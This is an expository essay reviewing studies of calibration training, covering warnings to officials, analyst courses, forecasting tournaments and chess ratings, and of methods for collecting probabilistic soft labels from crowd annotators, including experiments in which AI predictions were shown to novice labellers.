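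Inflation forecasters can learn much more from an outcome than people answering quiz questions can. Someone who predicts 6% inflation and sees 3% learns something about inflation that will help with the next forecast, whereas finding out that Rome is not south of New York teaches a quiz-taker nothing about the population of Helsinki. Outcome feedback on a repeated task therefore partly teaches people about the task itself, which may also be why it improved resolution in Baranski and Petrusic's visual tasks.

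Labelling cells is also a repeated task. An annotator who sees the right answer after each image may get better at recognising blasts without becoming better calibrated, as the students at the art lecture did with paintings.

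## Calibration courses and what they teach

Organisations that want better confidence reports from many people use ready-made courses lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, because they usually can't give each person a trainer. People often become less overconfident after these courses, but this can happen in two very different ways.

Suppose an annotator reports 80% confidence in every label. Half of the images are clear and half are blurry, and she labels 90% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurry ones correctly. Overall she is right 75% of the time, so she is overconfident by five percentage points. A course might teach her to lower her confidence to 75% for every label, or to match it to the type of image, reporting 90% for clear images and 60% for blurry ones.

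| Reports | Average overconfidence | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for everything | 5 points | 0 | 0.1900 |
| 75% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 90% for clear images, 60% for blurry ones | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1650 |

An overconfident annotator who takes a calibration course may learn to judge which of her answers are likely to be right, or she may learn only to report lower confidence on everything. Her overconfidence disappears either way, so a study that measures only the average can't tell which she learned. Researchers can tell by measuring resolution, which is how well her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or by also testing her on a task where she starts out underconfident. If she has learned only to be less sure, her calibration on that task will get worse.

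### Two minutes of reading

Friedman used a survey of national security officials to try the shortest course. Before the questions began, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading a text about earlier participants. In it, he explained that those participants had been overconfident, showed their calibration curve, and pointed out that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer. The officials who read the text had a mean Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't.

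Almost all of this improvement came from caution. The officials' reports were on average 23 points away from 50% with the text and 28 points away without it. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this change, with plausible values from 65 to 148%, so caution may explain all of it.

A simple calculation points the same way. Suppose a computer had taken the answers of the officials who didn't see the text and moved each one 18% of the way towards 50%, so that 90% became 83%. Let D be the average squared distance of their reports from 50%. Multiplying every distance by k changes their Brier score from 0.291 to

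0.25 + 0.041k − k(1 − k)D

where 0.041 is the difference between 0.291 and 0.25. Here k is 0.82, which brings the average distance down from 28 to 23 points. D can't be smaller than 0.28² ≈ 0.078, so the new score is about 0.272 or better. The officials who read the text did no better than this, although they could choose which answers to change and the computer couldn't.

Both groups still scored worse than someone who always answers 50%, so even the warned officials weren't cautious enough.

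Friedman's warning worked better than the one Gigerenzer and colleagues gave in Konstanz, where students who were told that most people overestimate their knowledge stayed as confident as those who hadn't been told. Friedman's warning showed officials how far off people like them had been at each level of confidence, and explained what to do about it. That specificity may be why it worked better, but this is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, including their size.

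### A longer course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course, Calibrated Probability Assessments, on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course typically takes three to four hours and consists of six video lessons with 200 practice questions. Half of the questions use the half-range format, and trainees answer the other half with 90% ranges. After each set, trainees see the right answers, their progress, and how earlier participants did.

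The course builds up to a routine for every judgment:

1. Make a first estimate. For a range, start extremely wide.
2. Compare the estimate with an equivalent bet.
3. Assume that the estimate is wrong, explain why, and revise it.
4. Make any further adjustment that the feedback on earlier tests recommends.

In the equivalent bet, someone who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between two games with a $1,000 prize. They win the first if their answer is right, and the second is a wheel spin with an 80% chance of winning. They lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel, raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer, and repeat the comparison until they have no preference. For a 90% range, they test each end separately against a wheel with a 95% chance.

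The bet can raise or lower stated confidence but, like a proper scoring rule, it can't correct a sincere but mistaken belief. The third step, which resembles Koriat and colleagues' request for contrary reasons, can correct such a belief. But it pushes people towards lower confidence or a wider range even if they were already calibrated or underconfident.

The analysts took a test about a week before the course and another soon after it, usually within a day or two. Each test had 20 two-choice questions and 20 range questions about the populations of large urban areas. Kelly and Mandel had matched the two sets of questions using an earlier experiment. Their averages and test statistics imply roughly these results:

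| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true value (target 90%) | 40% | 75% |
| Average confidence on two-choice questions | 70% | 62% |
| Share correct on two-choice questions | 80% | 76% |

The course removed most of a very large bias on range questions. On two-choice questions, the analysts went from about 10 points underconfident before the course to about 14 after it. This understates the change, because they happened to get fewer of these questions right the second time. If they had got 80% right again, they would have been about 18 points underconfident.

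Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had mainly learned to be less confident. They say they were lucky to have used both tasks, because the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges and harmful if they had tested only two-choice questions. Friedman cites their study as evidence that a video course improved analysts' accuracy, but leaves out the two-choice results.

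There was no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the first test. Analysts who found it difficult might have been more careful the next time. This alone seems unlikely to have nearly doubled the share of ranges that contained the true value, but measuring how much the course contributed would require a control group.

#### Did the analysts learn when to be sure?

Analysts' changes on range questions were uncorrelated with their changes on two-choice questions. Kelly and Mandel take this as further evidence against a general improvement in judging one's own accuracy, which should have shown up on both tasks.

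I don't think this argument is strong. A general habit of caution should also have shown up on both tasks, since the analysts who took the warnings most seriously would have both widened their ranges and lowered their confidence. The tests were also short, with only 20 two-choice questions each, so chance alone typically moves the change in a person's score by about 13 points in either direction, enough to hide a real connection.

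After the second test, the analysts rated how familiar they were with each urban area. Well-calibrated people can give narrower ranges for places they know well and still include the true value 90% of the time. The analysts gave slightly narrower ranges for familiar places, but these ranges contained the true population less often than the others did. The correlation was small (−0.14), and there were no ratings from before the course to compare it with. Still, the analysts trusted their familiarity with a place too much, even though they had just finished several hours of training.

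The course leans towards caution. It includes several warnings that most people are overconfident, and its tables have two grades of overconfidence, "slightly" and "extremely", but only one of underconfidence. Kelly and Mandel suggest that giving equal attention to both errors might work better.

The course also gives trainees unreliable feedback on their own results. It tells them they aren't yet calibrated if their score on 20 two-choice questions differs by more than two from the number they expected to get right. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% sure of every answer will fail this check about one time in five. For ranges, the course tells trainees they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 out of 20 contain the true value. Someone whose ranges contain it only 75% of the time, like the average analyst after the course, will still get at least 14 about four times in five.

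### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence that a short course can do more than lower confidence. This research team recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date.

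*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasters randomly assigned to a course of under an hour with forecasters who got no training. The course covered the difference between calibration and resolution, common biases, and how to revise a forecast when news comes in. Trainees also learned to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. For example, to judge whether a leader will fall within a year, a forecaster can first look up how often leaders in similar positions have fallen.

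The trained forecasters did better in all four years. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better according to the paper's summary, although the figure for the second year is 12%. In the first year, the average score was 0.38 with training in probability and 0.42 without training. The tournament used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so for questions with two outcomes these averages correspond to 0.19 and 0.21 on the scale used here.

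A better Brier score can come from better calibration, better resolution or both. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined calibration in the competition's first three years, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. It defined a forecaster's confidence as the probability they gave to the outcome they considered most likely. It tested the effects of training and of working in online teams of about 15, whose members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning.

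| Forecasters | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Moore and colleagues report that overconfidence fell from about 3% in general to 1% with both training and teams. Among people who worked alone, training cut overconfidence by more than half. The further fall within teams, from 2.8 to 0.7 points, wasn't statistically significant.

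About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and one-third from more correct forecasts, whereas Friedman's officials only became more cautious. Teams instead made people more confident, but raised the share of correct forecasts by more.

The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the forecasters became better judges of their own accuracy, because they may just have known more about the questions. Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often than untrained ones in every year. In the third year, they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the untrained. Chang and colleagues could attribute part of the improvement to these extra revisions in two of the four years. An annotator who labels each image only once has no chance to revise.

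Comparison classes may also have helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which parts of the course they had used, and their forecasts were more accurate when they had used a comparison class. But they chose when to use one, so this could be because better forecasters used them more often. The lessons on political science, which the team added in the third year, showed no such link with accuracy.

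Training did not eliminate overconfidence in forecasts of 100%. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, but forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time. Moore and colleagues found this drop in all four groups. People who had learned to be slightly less confident on average still couldn't tell when certainty was justified. Many of the worst mistakes came from people who made extreme forecasts soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare them to baseball players swinging for a home run. The public leaderboard may have encouraged this, as contests often do.

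These volunteers were also unusual. Nearly two-thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. Even those with no training and no team were only about four points overconfident. Moore and colleagues can't say why the volunteers were so well calibrated from the start.

### How long the effects last

Friedman tested his officials minutes after they read the text, and Kelly and Mandel usually tested their analysts within days. Friedman says repeated surveys would be needed to see whether such training produces lasting improvement or just makes people cautious for a while.

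In the Good Judgment Project, the effect of training was about as large at the end of a forecasting year, which lasted about nine months, as at the beginning. Returning forecasters usually stayed in the same group, trained or untrained, but the team revised the course every year, so the later results don't show how long the effect of a single hour of training would last. Forecasters also received Brier scores throughout, which may have reminded them of what they had learned.

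Those scores didn't improve calibration by themselves, since people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one. Chang and colleagues likewise found that previous experience alone didn't improve accuracy. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans had the same average score of 0.39. An hour of instruction improved forecasts in a way that a year or more of scored forecasting did not, although there was little overconfidence left to remove.

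As a question approached its closing date, forecasters became more accurate and more confident at about the same rate, so they could tell that they knew more than they had a month earlier. They were much worse at telling which subjects they knew best, since their ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with their accuracy.

### Whether they carry over to other topics

A habit of caution should transfer easily, because people can apply it without knowing anything about the new topic. The analysts practised on general knowledge and then gave much wider ranges for urban populations. The same habit made them more underconfident on the two-choice questions. The change in confidence therefore transferred, but whether it helped depended on whether they were already overconfident or underconfident on the task.

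*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports similar transfer. In a tournament lasting eleven weeks, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football. The app's training wasn't specific to football and took less than half an hour. Students who did the more challenging version were modestly less overconfident, better calibrated and more accurate.

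The comparison is weaker than a planned randomised test. The researchers used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad groups with similar characteristics and compares trained and untrained people within each group. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how seriously a student took the tournament. The study was also exploratory, which makes a chance finding more likely, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

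The larger experiments by Martin and Mandel found no improvement, even on the topic people practised. They used scoring rules that Greenberg had designed for a free training app commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy later removed hundreds of confusing or badly formed questions from the app's practice on ranges. Such questions can teach people to be underconfident, as misleading gold items can.

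Kelly and Mandel propose varying question difficulty in both the training and the test to separate the two lessons properly. If people train on hard questions and then become underconfident on easy ones, they have learned only to be less sure. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had trained months earlier partly fit this pattern, because they adjusted to question difficulty no better than untrained people did.

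### Chess players and their ratings

Tournament chess players receive constant feedback without any calibration course. Chess organisations publish a rating for every player and update it as results come in. Under the standard Elo formula, a player whose rating is D points higher than an opponent's should score, on average, this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 chess players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, the players said their true ability was 89 points above their rating. Under the Elo formula, that means expecting to score 63% against someone with the same rating, when the correct figure is 50%. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*,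 about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. A rating lags behind the ability of someone who is improving quickly, so some players may have been right but played too few games for their rating to catch up. This is unlikely to explain why nearly nine in ten fell short.

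Players with low ratings overestimated themselves the most, while the top players were calibrated. Luck may exaggerate this contrast, because some low ratings reflect recent bad luck and some high ones recent good luck. But the effects of luck should roughly cancel out across all players, so they can't explain why the average player claimed 89 points more than their rating.

Chess players get feedback on their skill through results and ratings, but nobody asks them for a probability before each game and later shows them a calibration curve. The study therefore doesn't test whether calibration training works or lasts. It does make it less plausible that people will correct their confidence on their own just by seeing enough results.

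Feedback may still teach players something about their chances. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked chess and poker players how well they would do compared with the others in a tournament. Both groups overestimated themselves. The poker players' forecasts were otherwise no better than random guesses, while the chess players had some idea of which tournaments would go well for them. Chess players know more about their opponents' ability, and luck matters less in their game.

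People can also underrate their overall ability while being overconfident in single answers. In the second year of the forecasting tournament, people rated their expertise on each question by placing themselves in one of five equal groups. An unbiased crowd would average 3, but they averaged 2.44, so they thought they knew less than the others. Yet their forecasts were slightly overconfident. Asking annotators how good they are at a task is therefore a poor substitute for checking the confidence they report on each item.

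## Collecting probabilities from crowd annotators

Most builders of image datasets don't collect annotators' confidence, so nobody can check it item by item. They ask one annotator to name one class per image, which gives a hard label such as "cat". A soft label spreads probability over the possible classes, such as 70% cat and 30% dog.

Dataset builders can make soft labels without asking for probabilities, by having several annotators each choose one class (a hard label) and counting the votes. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues collected about 51 hard labels for each of 10,000 photos from CIFAR-10, whose tiny, blurry images fall into ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. If 36 of 51 people choose "cat", the photo's soft label is 71% cat.

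Each vote carries little information. If a share q of all people would choose "cat", the share among n voters typically misses q by

√(q(1 − q)/n)

If a share q of annotators would vote yes, the yes share among n voters typically misses q by √(q(1 − q)/n). When q is 70%, this is 19 points with six voters and 6 points with 51. One annotator who estimates q directly, and typically misses by e, is therefore worth q(1 − q)/e² votes. At the same q, an estimate that misses by 20 points is worth about five votes, and one that misses by 10 points is worth 21. This assumes that the errors are random. If all annotators estimate 15 points too high, averaging their estimates won't reduce that error.

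Votes can also hide doubt completely. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, describe a hypothetical image that every annotator thinks is 51% likely to show one class and 49% likely to show another. The annotators all vote for the first class, so the soft label gives it 100%, however many people vote.

### The CIFAR-10S experiment

Collins and colleagues asked 248 people on Prolific to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which had divided the earlier voters. About six people saw each image. They entered

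1. the most likely class and its probability
2. the second most likely class and its probability, if they wished
3. any classes that the image definitely didn't show.

These entries usually leave some probability unassigned. If someone enters 70% for truck and 20% for automobile, the remaining 10% could go evenly to the other eight classes, at 1.25% each. The researchers' fullest method gives it only to those of the eight that the person hasn't ruled out. If those are ship and airplane, each gets 5%.

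When someone's probabilities add up to 100% but they haven't ruled out all the other classes, the method still reserves roughly 10% for those that remain. A person who enters 100% for truck and skips the third step therefore gets a label of about 90% truck. This may be a sensible precaution, but the label no longer exactly matches what the person reported.

The researchers then averaged the labels for each image and used them to train three image classifiers. They changed the labels of only 900 training images and kept the original hard labels for about 6,100 others. The table shows the average results on 3,000 other images from CIFAR-10H. Logarithmic loss measures how well the classifiers predicted the human votes, and lower is better in both columns.

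| Labels for the 900 images | Logarithmic loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| About 51 hard votes per image | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| About six probability reports per image | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Six reports were almost as useful as 51 votes. But labels with no information about the images improved calibration just as much. The classifiers may have become better calibrated simply because they learned to be less sure about difficult images. The logarithmic loss is better evidence that the annotators' reports were informative.

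The benefit of the exact percentages is less clear. Collins and colleagues also trained classifiers on labels that split the probability evenly between the two classes each person had picked. In this comparison, the classifiers received one person's label at a time. Even splits gave a loss of 1.30 and a calibration error of 0.180, while the stated probabilities gave 1.28 and 0.184. The researchers conclude that the probabilities help, but these differences are well within the margins of error.

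#### Fewer people but more time

Annotators took a median of 32 seconds per image to enter their probabilities, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a hard vote in CIFAR-10H. Six reports therefore take 192 seconds of work per image, about twice the roughly 92 seconds for 51 votes, but the new method needs less than an eighth as many people.

A builder could collect about 18 hard votes in the time one report takes. If 70% of people would choose the same class, the formula above implies that a report is worth the time only if it typically misses that share by less than 11 percentage points. Collins and colleagues accept that their method has no clear advantage once annotation time is taken into account. The method makes more sense when suitable annotators are hard to find, as with medical images.

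Asking annotators for only one class and its probability would also save time. It would take about 13 seconds if each of the five entries in the full version takes equally long. Classifiers trained on these simpler labels had a loss of 1.32, compared with 1.28 for the full version.

All the calibration figures in this study describe the classifiers, so they don't show whether the annotators were calibrated. An easy first check would have been to compare the average probability annotators gave their first choice with how often that choice matched the original CIFAR-10 label, which was about 84% of the time.

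### Bets, "unsure" buttons and ranges

Extra questions add proportionally less work when the item itself takes a long time to judge. In *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) asked 300 people on Mechanical Turk to listen to 20 ten-second recordings of artificial street noise and say whether they heard a jackhammer. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group only answered yes or no, and another also rated their confidence from 50 to 100%.

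The third group placed the same kind of bet as the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's course, but for a real bonus. For each recording, they chose five times between betting on their answer and playing a lottery whose chance of winning rose from 50% to 90%. Someone who preferred their own answer to the 60% lottery but not to the 70% one counted as 65% confident. One of the five choices, picked at random, determined the bonus, so people had a reason to choose honestly.

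People in both confidence groups gave more accurate yes-or-no answers than people who weren't asked about confidence. The extra question may have made them think again while they could still change their answer, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone changed one. So asking for confidence may improve hard labels even if nobody uses the confidence reports.

The median time for all 20 recordings was 6.5 minutes without a confidence question, 7.7 minutes with the rating and 7.2 minutes with the bets. That is about three extra seconds per recording for the rating and two for the bets. The estimate is rough because the software failed to time the two confidence groups, so the researchers recruited another 20 people for each. The mean times show no increase.

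Neither method was clearly better. The ratings were slightly better at separating recordings with a jackhammer from those without one when the researchers evaluated each person individually (p = 0.057), while the bets were better when the researchers averaged several people's reports. The methods also differed in pay, since people who gave ratings earned the same bonus for a right answer whatever confidence they reported.

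Méndez Méndez and colleagues measured how well the probabilities ranked the recordings, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. Their measure would stay the same if everyone's reports moved halfway towards 50%. They didn't test calibration, though they could have, because they had mixed the recordings themselves and knew every right answer.

#### Yes, no or unsure

Some researchers avoid percentages because people are often miscalibrated when they use them. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed images of digits to 480 people on Prolific. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. A "yes" counts as one point and an "unsure" as half a point. Dividing each digit's points by the annotator's total for that image gives the digit's probability. Someone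 who says "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 gets a label of 67% for 7 and 33% for 1.

This spares annotators from choosing a number, but the researchers choose one instead. It can also hide an annotator's doubt. If someone is unsure about 7 and says "no" to everything else, all of their half point goes to 7, so their label is 100%, the same as for someone who was certain. Pavlovic and colleagues found images with unanimous labels that some annotators had been unsure about.

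The researchers trained small neural networks on these labels and measured how far the networks' predictions were from the annotators' average label, with zero meaning a perfect match. The table shows one network's results on images that annotators disagreed about. Some were ordinary handwritten digits, and others were artificial blends of two digits.

| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Blended digits |
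|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft label, "unsure" counts half | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Soft label, "unsure" counts as "yes" | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Soft labels helped a great deal, but distinguishing "unsure" from "yes" made no difference. Recording which digits people considered possible was enough. Méndez Méndez and colleagues describe a similar finding by Chung and colleagues, whose annotators labeled facial expressions better when they ticked every plausible answer than when they stated probabilities.

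Pavlovic and colleagues point out that new annotations correct old mistakes, which can make soft labels look more useful than they are. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones. On blended digits that all annotators agreed about, replacing the original labels with the new majority labels raised one network's accuracy by 14.8 points, and switching to soft labels added only another 4.0. The comparison with the original hard labels in CIFAR-10S doesn't separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of making them soft.

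This study also tested the calibration of models, not annotators. Testing the annotators would mean checking how often a digit was right when they called it "unsure". That rate probably varies from person to person, and the researchers acknowledge that their method ignores such differences.

#### Ranges between examples

Ratings on a scale, such as how toxic an online comment is, need a different method. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) places five to seven example comments along the scale. The annotator moves one marker up from the bottom until she reaches an example she isn't confident is less toxic than the new comment, then moves another down from the top until she reaches one she isn't confident is more toxic. The range between the markers shows how precisely she can place the comment. Her earlier ratings become further examples.

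The researchers first tested the examples without the ranges. Compared with verbal labels such as "somewhat toxic", examples reduced the typical spread between annotators from 23% to 20% of the scale. When people rated how filling a meal looked, the spread fell from 20% to 18%.

Chen and colleagues call these ratings "calibrated", but they mean that annotators use the scale in the same way. In one task, annotators estimated the ages of people in photos. The researchers knew the real ages but couldn't test the calibration of the ranges, because annotators hadn't said how likely a range was to contain the true value. Asking for that probability would turn the method into an ordinary range task. The ranges already cost more to collect than single ratings.

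### What the probability refers to

The width of these ranges measured something different from disagreement between annotators, because one person can be unsure about a comment that most people find harmless, and two people can be sure of opposite answers. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) draws a similar distinction between items that are ambiguous because they lack context and disagreements that come from different perspectives or vague instructions.

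When competent people disagree, "80% sure" can therefore mean several things, and each needs a different test.

| Meaning of the report | Possible question | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the label is true | How likely is this cell to be a blast? | Compare it with a reliable diagnosis |
| The share of people who would choose the label | How many of 100 annotators would call this comment abusive? | Compare it with other annotators' labels |
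| Doubt about one's own reading | How sure are you of your own view? | See whether the person gives the same answer later |

The last test is weak, since someone who makes the same mistake every time will pass it.

The right answer can also differ between these meanings. Pavlovic and colleagues mention a digit that its writer meant as a 7 but that most people read as a 1. An annotator who gives "1" a probability of 80% may be right about how other people will read it and badly wrong about what the writer meant.

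The instructions for CIFAR-10S mixed these meanings. They asked for the probability of each class, but also told annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. An annotator who recognised a blurry frog but expected half of the others to miss it could sensibly have entered either 95% or 50%.

The same problem arises when people compare two answers from a language model. An annotator who is "80% sure that the first is better" could mean that it probably contains fewer factual errors, that four in five users would prefer it, or that they are still hesitating. Only the claim about factual errors is true or false regardless of anyone's preferences.

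Even the share of people who would choose a label depends partly on how they are asked. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compares two ways of asking crowd workers how parts of a text are related. One method produced slightly less varied labels than the other, whatever kind of text the workers read. An annotator's prediction of the votes could therefore be exactly right under one method and slightly wrong under the other.

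Researchers also have to decide how to turn votes into probabilities, for example by using the raw vote shares or by giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, compared four common methods on four language tasks and found that none was consistently the best for training models.

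### Majority votes as an answer key

Project managers often use the majority label as the right answer, which can make accurate confidence reports look miscalibrated. Suppose 70% of people would call each of a hundred comments abusive, and an annotator correctly estimates this share every time. The majority label is "abusive" for all hundred, so she looks 30 points underconfident, while someone who reports 100% every time looks perfectly calibrated. Feedback based on these labels would teach the first annotator to hide disagreement she had estimated correctly.

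In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that this happens with AI models. They created artificial data in which items in one group had a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another. They then adjusted a model's confidence to fit the majority labels. Its expected calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against labels drawn with the real probabilities.

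They found the same problem with human labels. On CIFAR-10H, a model adjusted to majority labels had an error of 4.3% against individual votes, while one adjusted to all the votes had an error of 1.5%. On a set of sentence pairs where 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, the corresponding errors for one model were 10.6% and 3.2%. The calibration errors in the CIFAR-10S experiment also have this problem, because Collins and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the most probable class in the human label.

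When Tao and colleagues used one randomly chosen vote per image instead of all 51, the model was just as well calibrated. A single vote is unreliable for any one image, but over many images the votes appear in the right proportions, whereas majority labels always leave out the minority votes.

A manager could test annotators in the same way. If annotators report what share of people would choose a label, the manager can compare each report with one randomly chosen colleague's label and average the results over many items. This doesn't work if annotators report the probability that a cell is a blast, because the colleague's label may be wrong.

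### Mistakes in the answer key

Even when each item has one true answer, the key may contain errors. Suppose the key for a set of cells wrongly marks 10% of normal cells as blasts and correctly marks 80% of blasts. If a share m of the cells in a group really are blasts, the key will mark this share as blasts:

0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) · m

A perfectly calibrated annotator will then appear over-extreme.

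| Annotator's report | Share that are blasts | Share marked as blasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% |

Hanada and Futami's *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) analyses this problem for AI predictions, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Testing more items doesn't remove the bias, and averaging several annotators' labels or taking a majority vote may not either.

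If the manager knows the key's error rates, they can reverse the calculation by subtracting 0.10 from 0.73 and dividing by 0.70, which gives the true 90%. If the rates are unknown, Hanada and Futami estimate them from how often three or more annotators agree about the same items. This works only if annotators make mistakes independently of each other given the true answer, so it can fail if they all misread the same misleading image.

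The correction also assumes that the key's error rates don't depend on the annotator's reported confidence. This is doubtful with human annotators, because a cell that makes one person unsure will often have confused the people who made the key. The key would then contain fewer errors where the annotator was confident, so a correction based on average error rates would overshoot. In the example, if the key marks 85% of the cells in the 90% group as blasts, the corrected figure is an impossible 107%.

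Hanada and Futami tested their method on photos that an AI model had sorted into animals and vehicles. Three people had labelled each photo, and the study treated the original CIFAR-10 labels as correct. Adjusting the model to fit the three people's average answer reduced its calibration error against their labels from 2.8% to 0.45%, but increased its error against the original labels. Adjusting it with the estimated error rates increased its error against the three people's labels and reduced it against the original labels.

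## Training crowd annotators

Researchers can test directly whether training improves crowd workers' calibration if they have a reliable answer key. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman and colleagues used blood-cell images that three specialists had classified unanimously. They tried to improve the reports of the 300 novices they had recruited through Mechanical Turk by showing them an AI model's predictions.

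### Learning from a cautious AI

Everyone began by studying forty labelled cells. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Workers judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each.
2. They made 100 more judgments and saw the AI model's prediction after each, instead of the right answer.
3. They made 180 judgments without answers or AI. Their Brier score in this phase determined their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

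All the workers knew that the model was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see its predictions in one of three forms. One group saw the model's original probabilities. These were much closer to 50% than the model's accuracy warranted, because it had been trained to predict the average probability reported by skilled annotators, after statistical correction. A second group saw probabilities recalibrated to match the model's accuracy, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

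The table compares the first phase with the last. "Accuracy" is the share of reports on the right side of 50%.

| What workers saw | Calibration error | Slope α | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.29 → 0.55 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Labels only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

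Only the cautious probabilities improved calibration. Workers who saw them made fewer extreme reports, but their reports were still too extreme. With a slope of 0.55, a report of 90% corresponds to a true frequency of about 77%, up from 65% before.

Adding up the parts of the Brier score shows that the workers who had seen the cautious probabilities improved from roughly 0.255 to 0.223, while the other two groups ended at about 0.257 and 0.265. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so only the first group ended up doing better than that on average.

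Their resolution also rose, but not clearly more than in the other groups. The gain was 0.006 larger than in the labels-only group, with plausible values from −0.003 to 0.014, so a modest real benefit is still possible.

### Did workers learn which cells to doubt?

These workers could have become better calibrated by moving all their reports towards 50%, or by learning to save high probabilities for clear cells. Hegeman and colleagues tried to find out which they had done:

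1. They fitted a linear-in-log-odds curve to each worker's reports in the first and last phases.
2. They replaced each report with the true frequency that the curve gave for it, such as 65% for a report of 90%.
3. They compared how widely these corrected probabilities were spread in the two phases.

The correction cancels out any general change in caution. Suppose a worker reports either 90% or 10% for every cell and is right 70% of the time. The correction changes her reports to 70% and 30%. If she then learns to report 70% and 30% herself, the corrected probabilities stay the same.

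But suppose she learns to tell clear cells from doubtful ones. She now gives half the cells she thinks are blasts an 85% chance and the other half a 55% chance, and both figures are accurate. The average is still 70%, but the probabilities are more spread out. In 1951 David Blackwell showed that spreading probabilities out in this way makes them at least as useful as before for every decision. For example, a doctor who acts only when the chance of cancer exceeds 80% would act on a report of 85% but never on one of 70%.

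The corrected probabilities became very slightly more spread out in all three groups. Workers who had seen probabilities did not obviously differ from those who had seen only labels, which did not show how doubtful each cell was. So the workers in the cautious group seem to have learned the model's general level of certainty without learning which cells deserved doubt. Kelly and Mandel's analysts also became more cautious in general, but for the novice workers caution was the right correction.

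This evidence is weaker than the result for calibration. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis, and they judged the spread from graphs without a statistical test. A hundred predictions may also be too few for a novice to learn what makes a cell ambiguous.

The experiment also had no group that received only advice to be less extreme. Friedman's two-minute text made officials more cautious without any AI, so a short warning might have worked as well here. The researchers used one task and one model, and tested everyone in the same session, so the results don't show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to other tasks.

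### Describing a model and teaching a learner

The recalibrated probabilities matched the model's accuracy but were a poor example for the workers. Probabilities near 0 or 100% for most cells are appropriate for a model that is right 94% of the time, but not for a novice who is right 70% of the time. A perfect model's calibrated probabilities would all be 0 or 100%, so showing them to workers would be the same as showing them the right answers.

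Hegeman and colleagues therefore treat describing a model and teaching a learner as separate purposes that may need different numbers. They think the calibrated probability should remain available, and that anyone who changes it for teaching should say so rather than secretly misreport the model's uncertainty.

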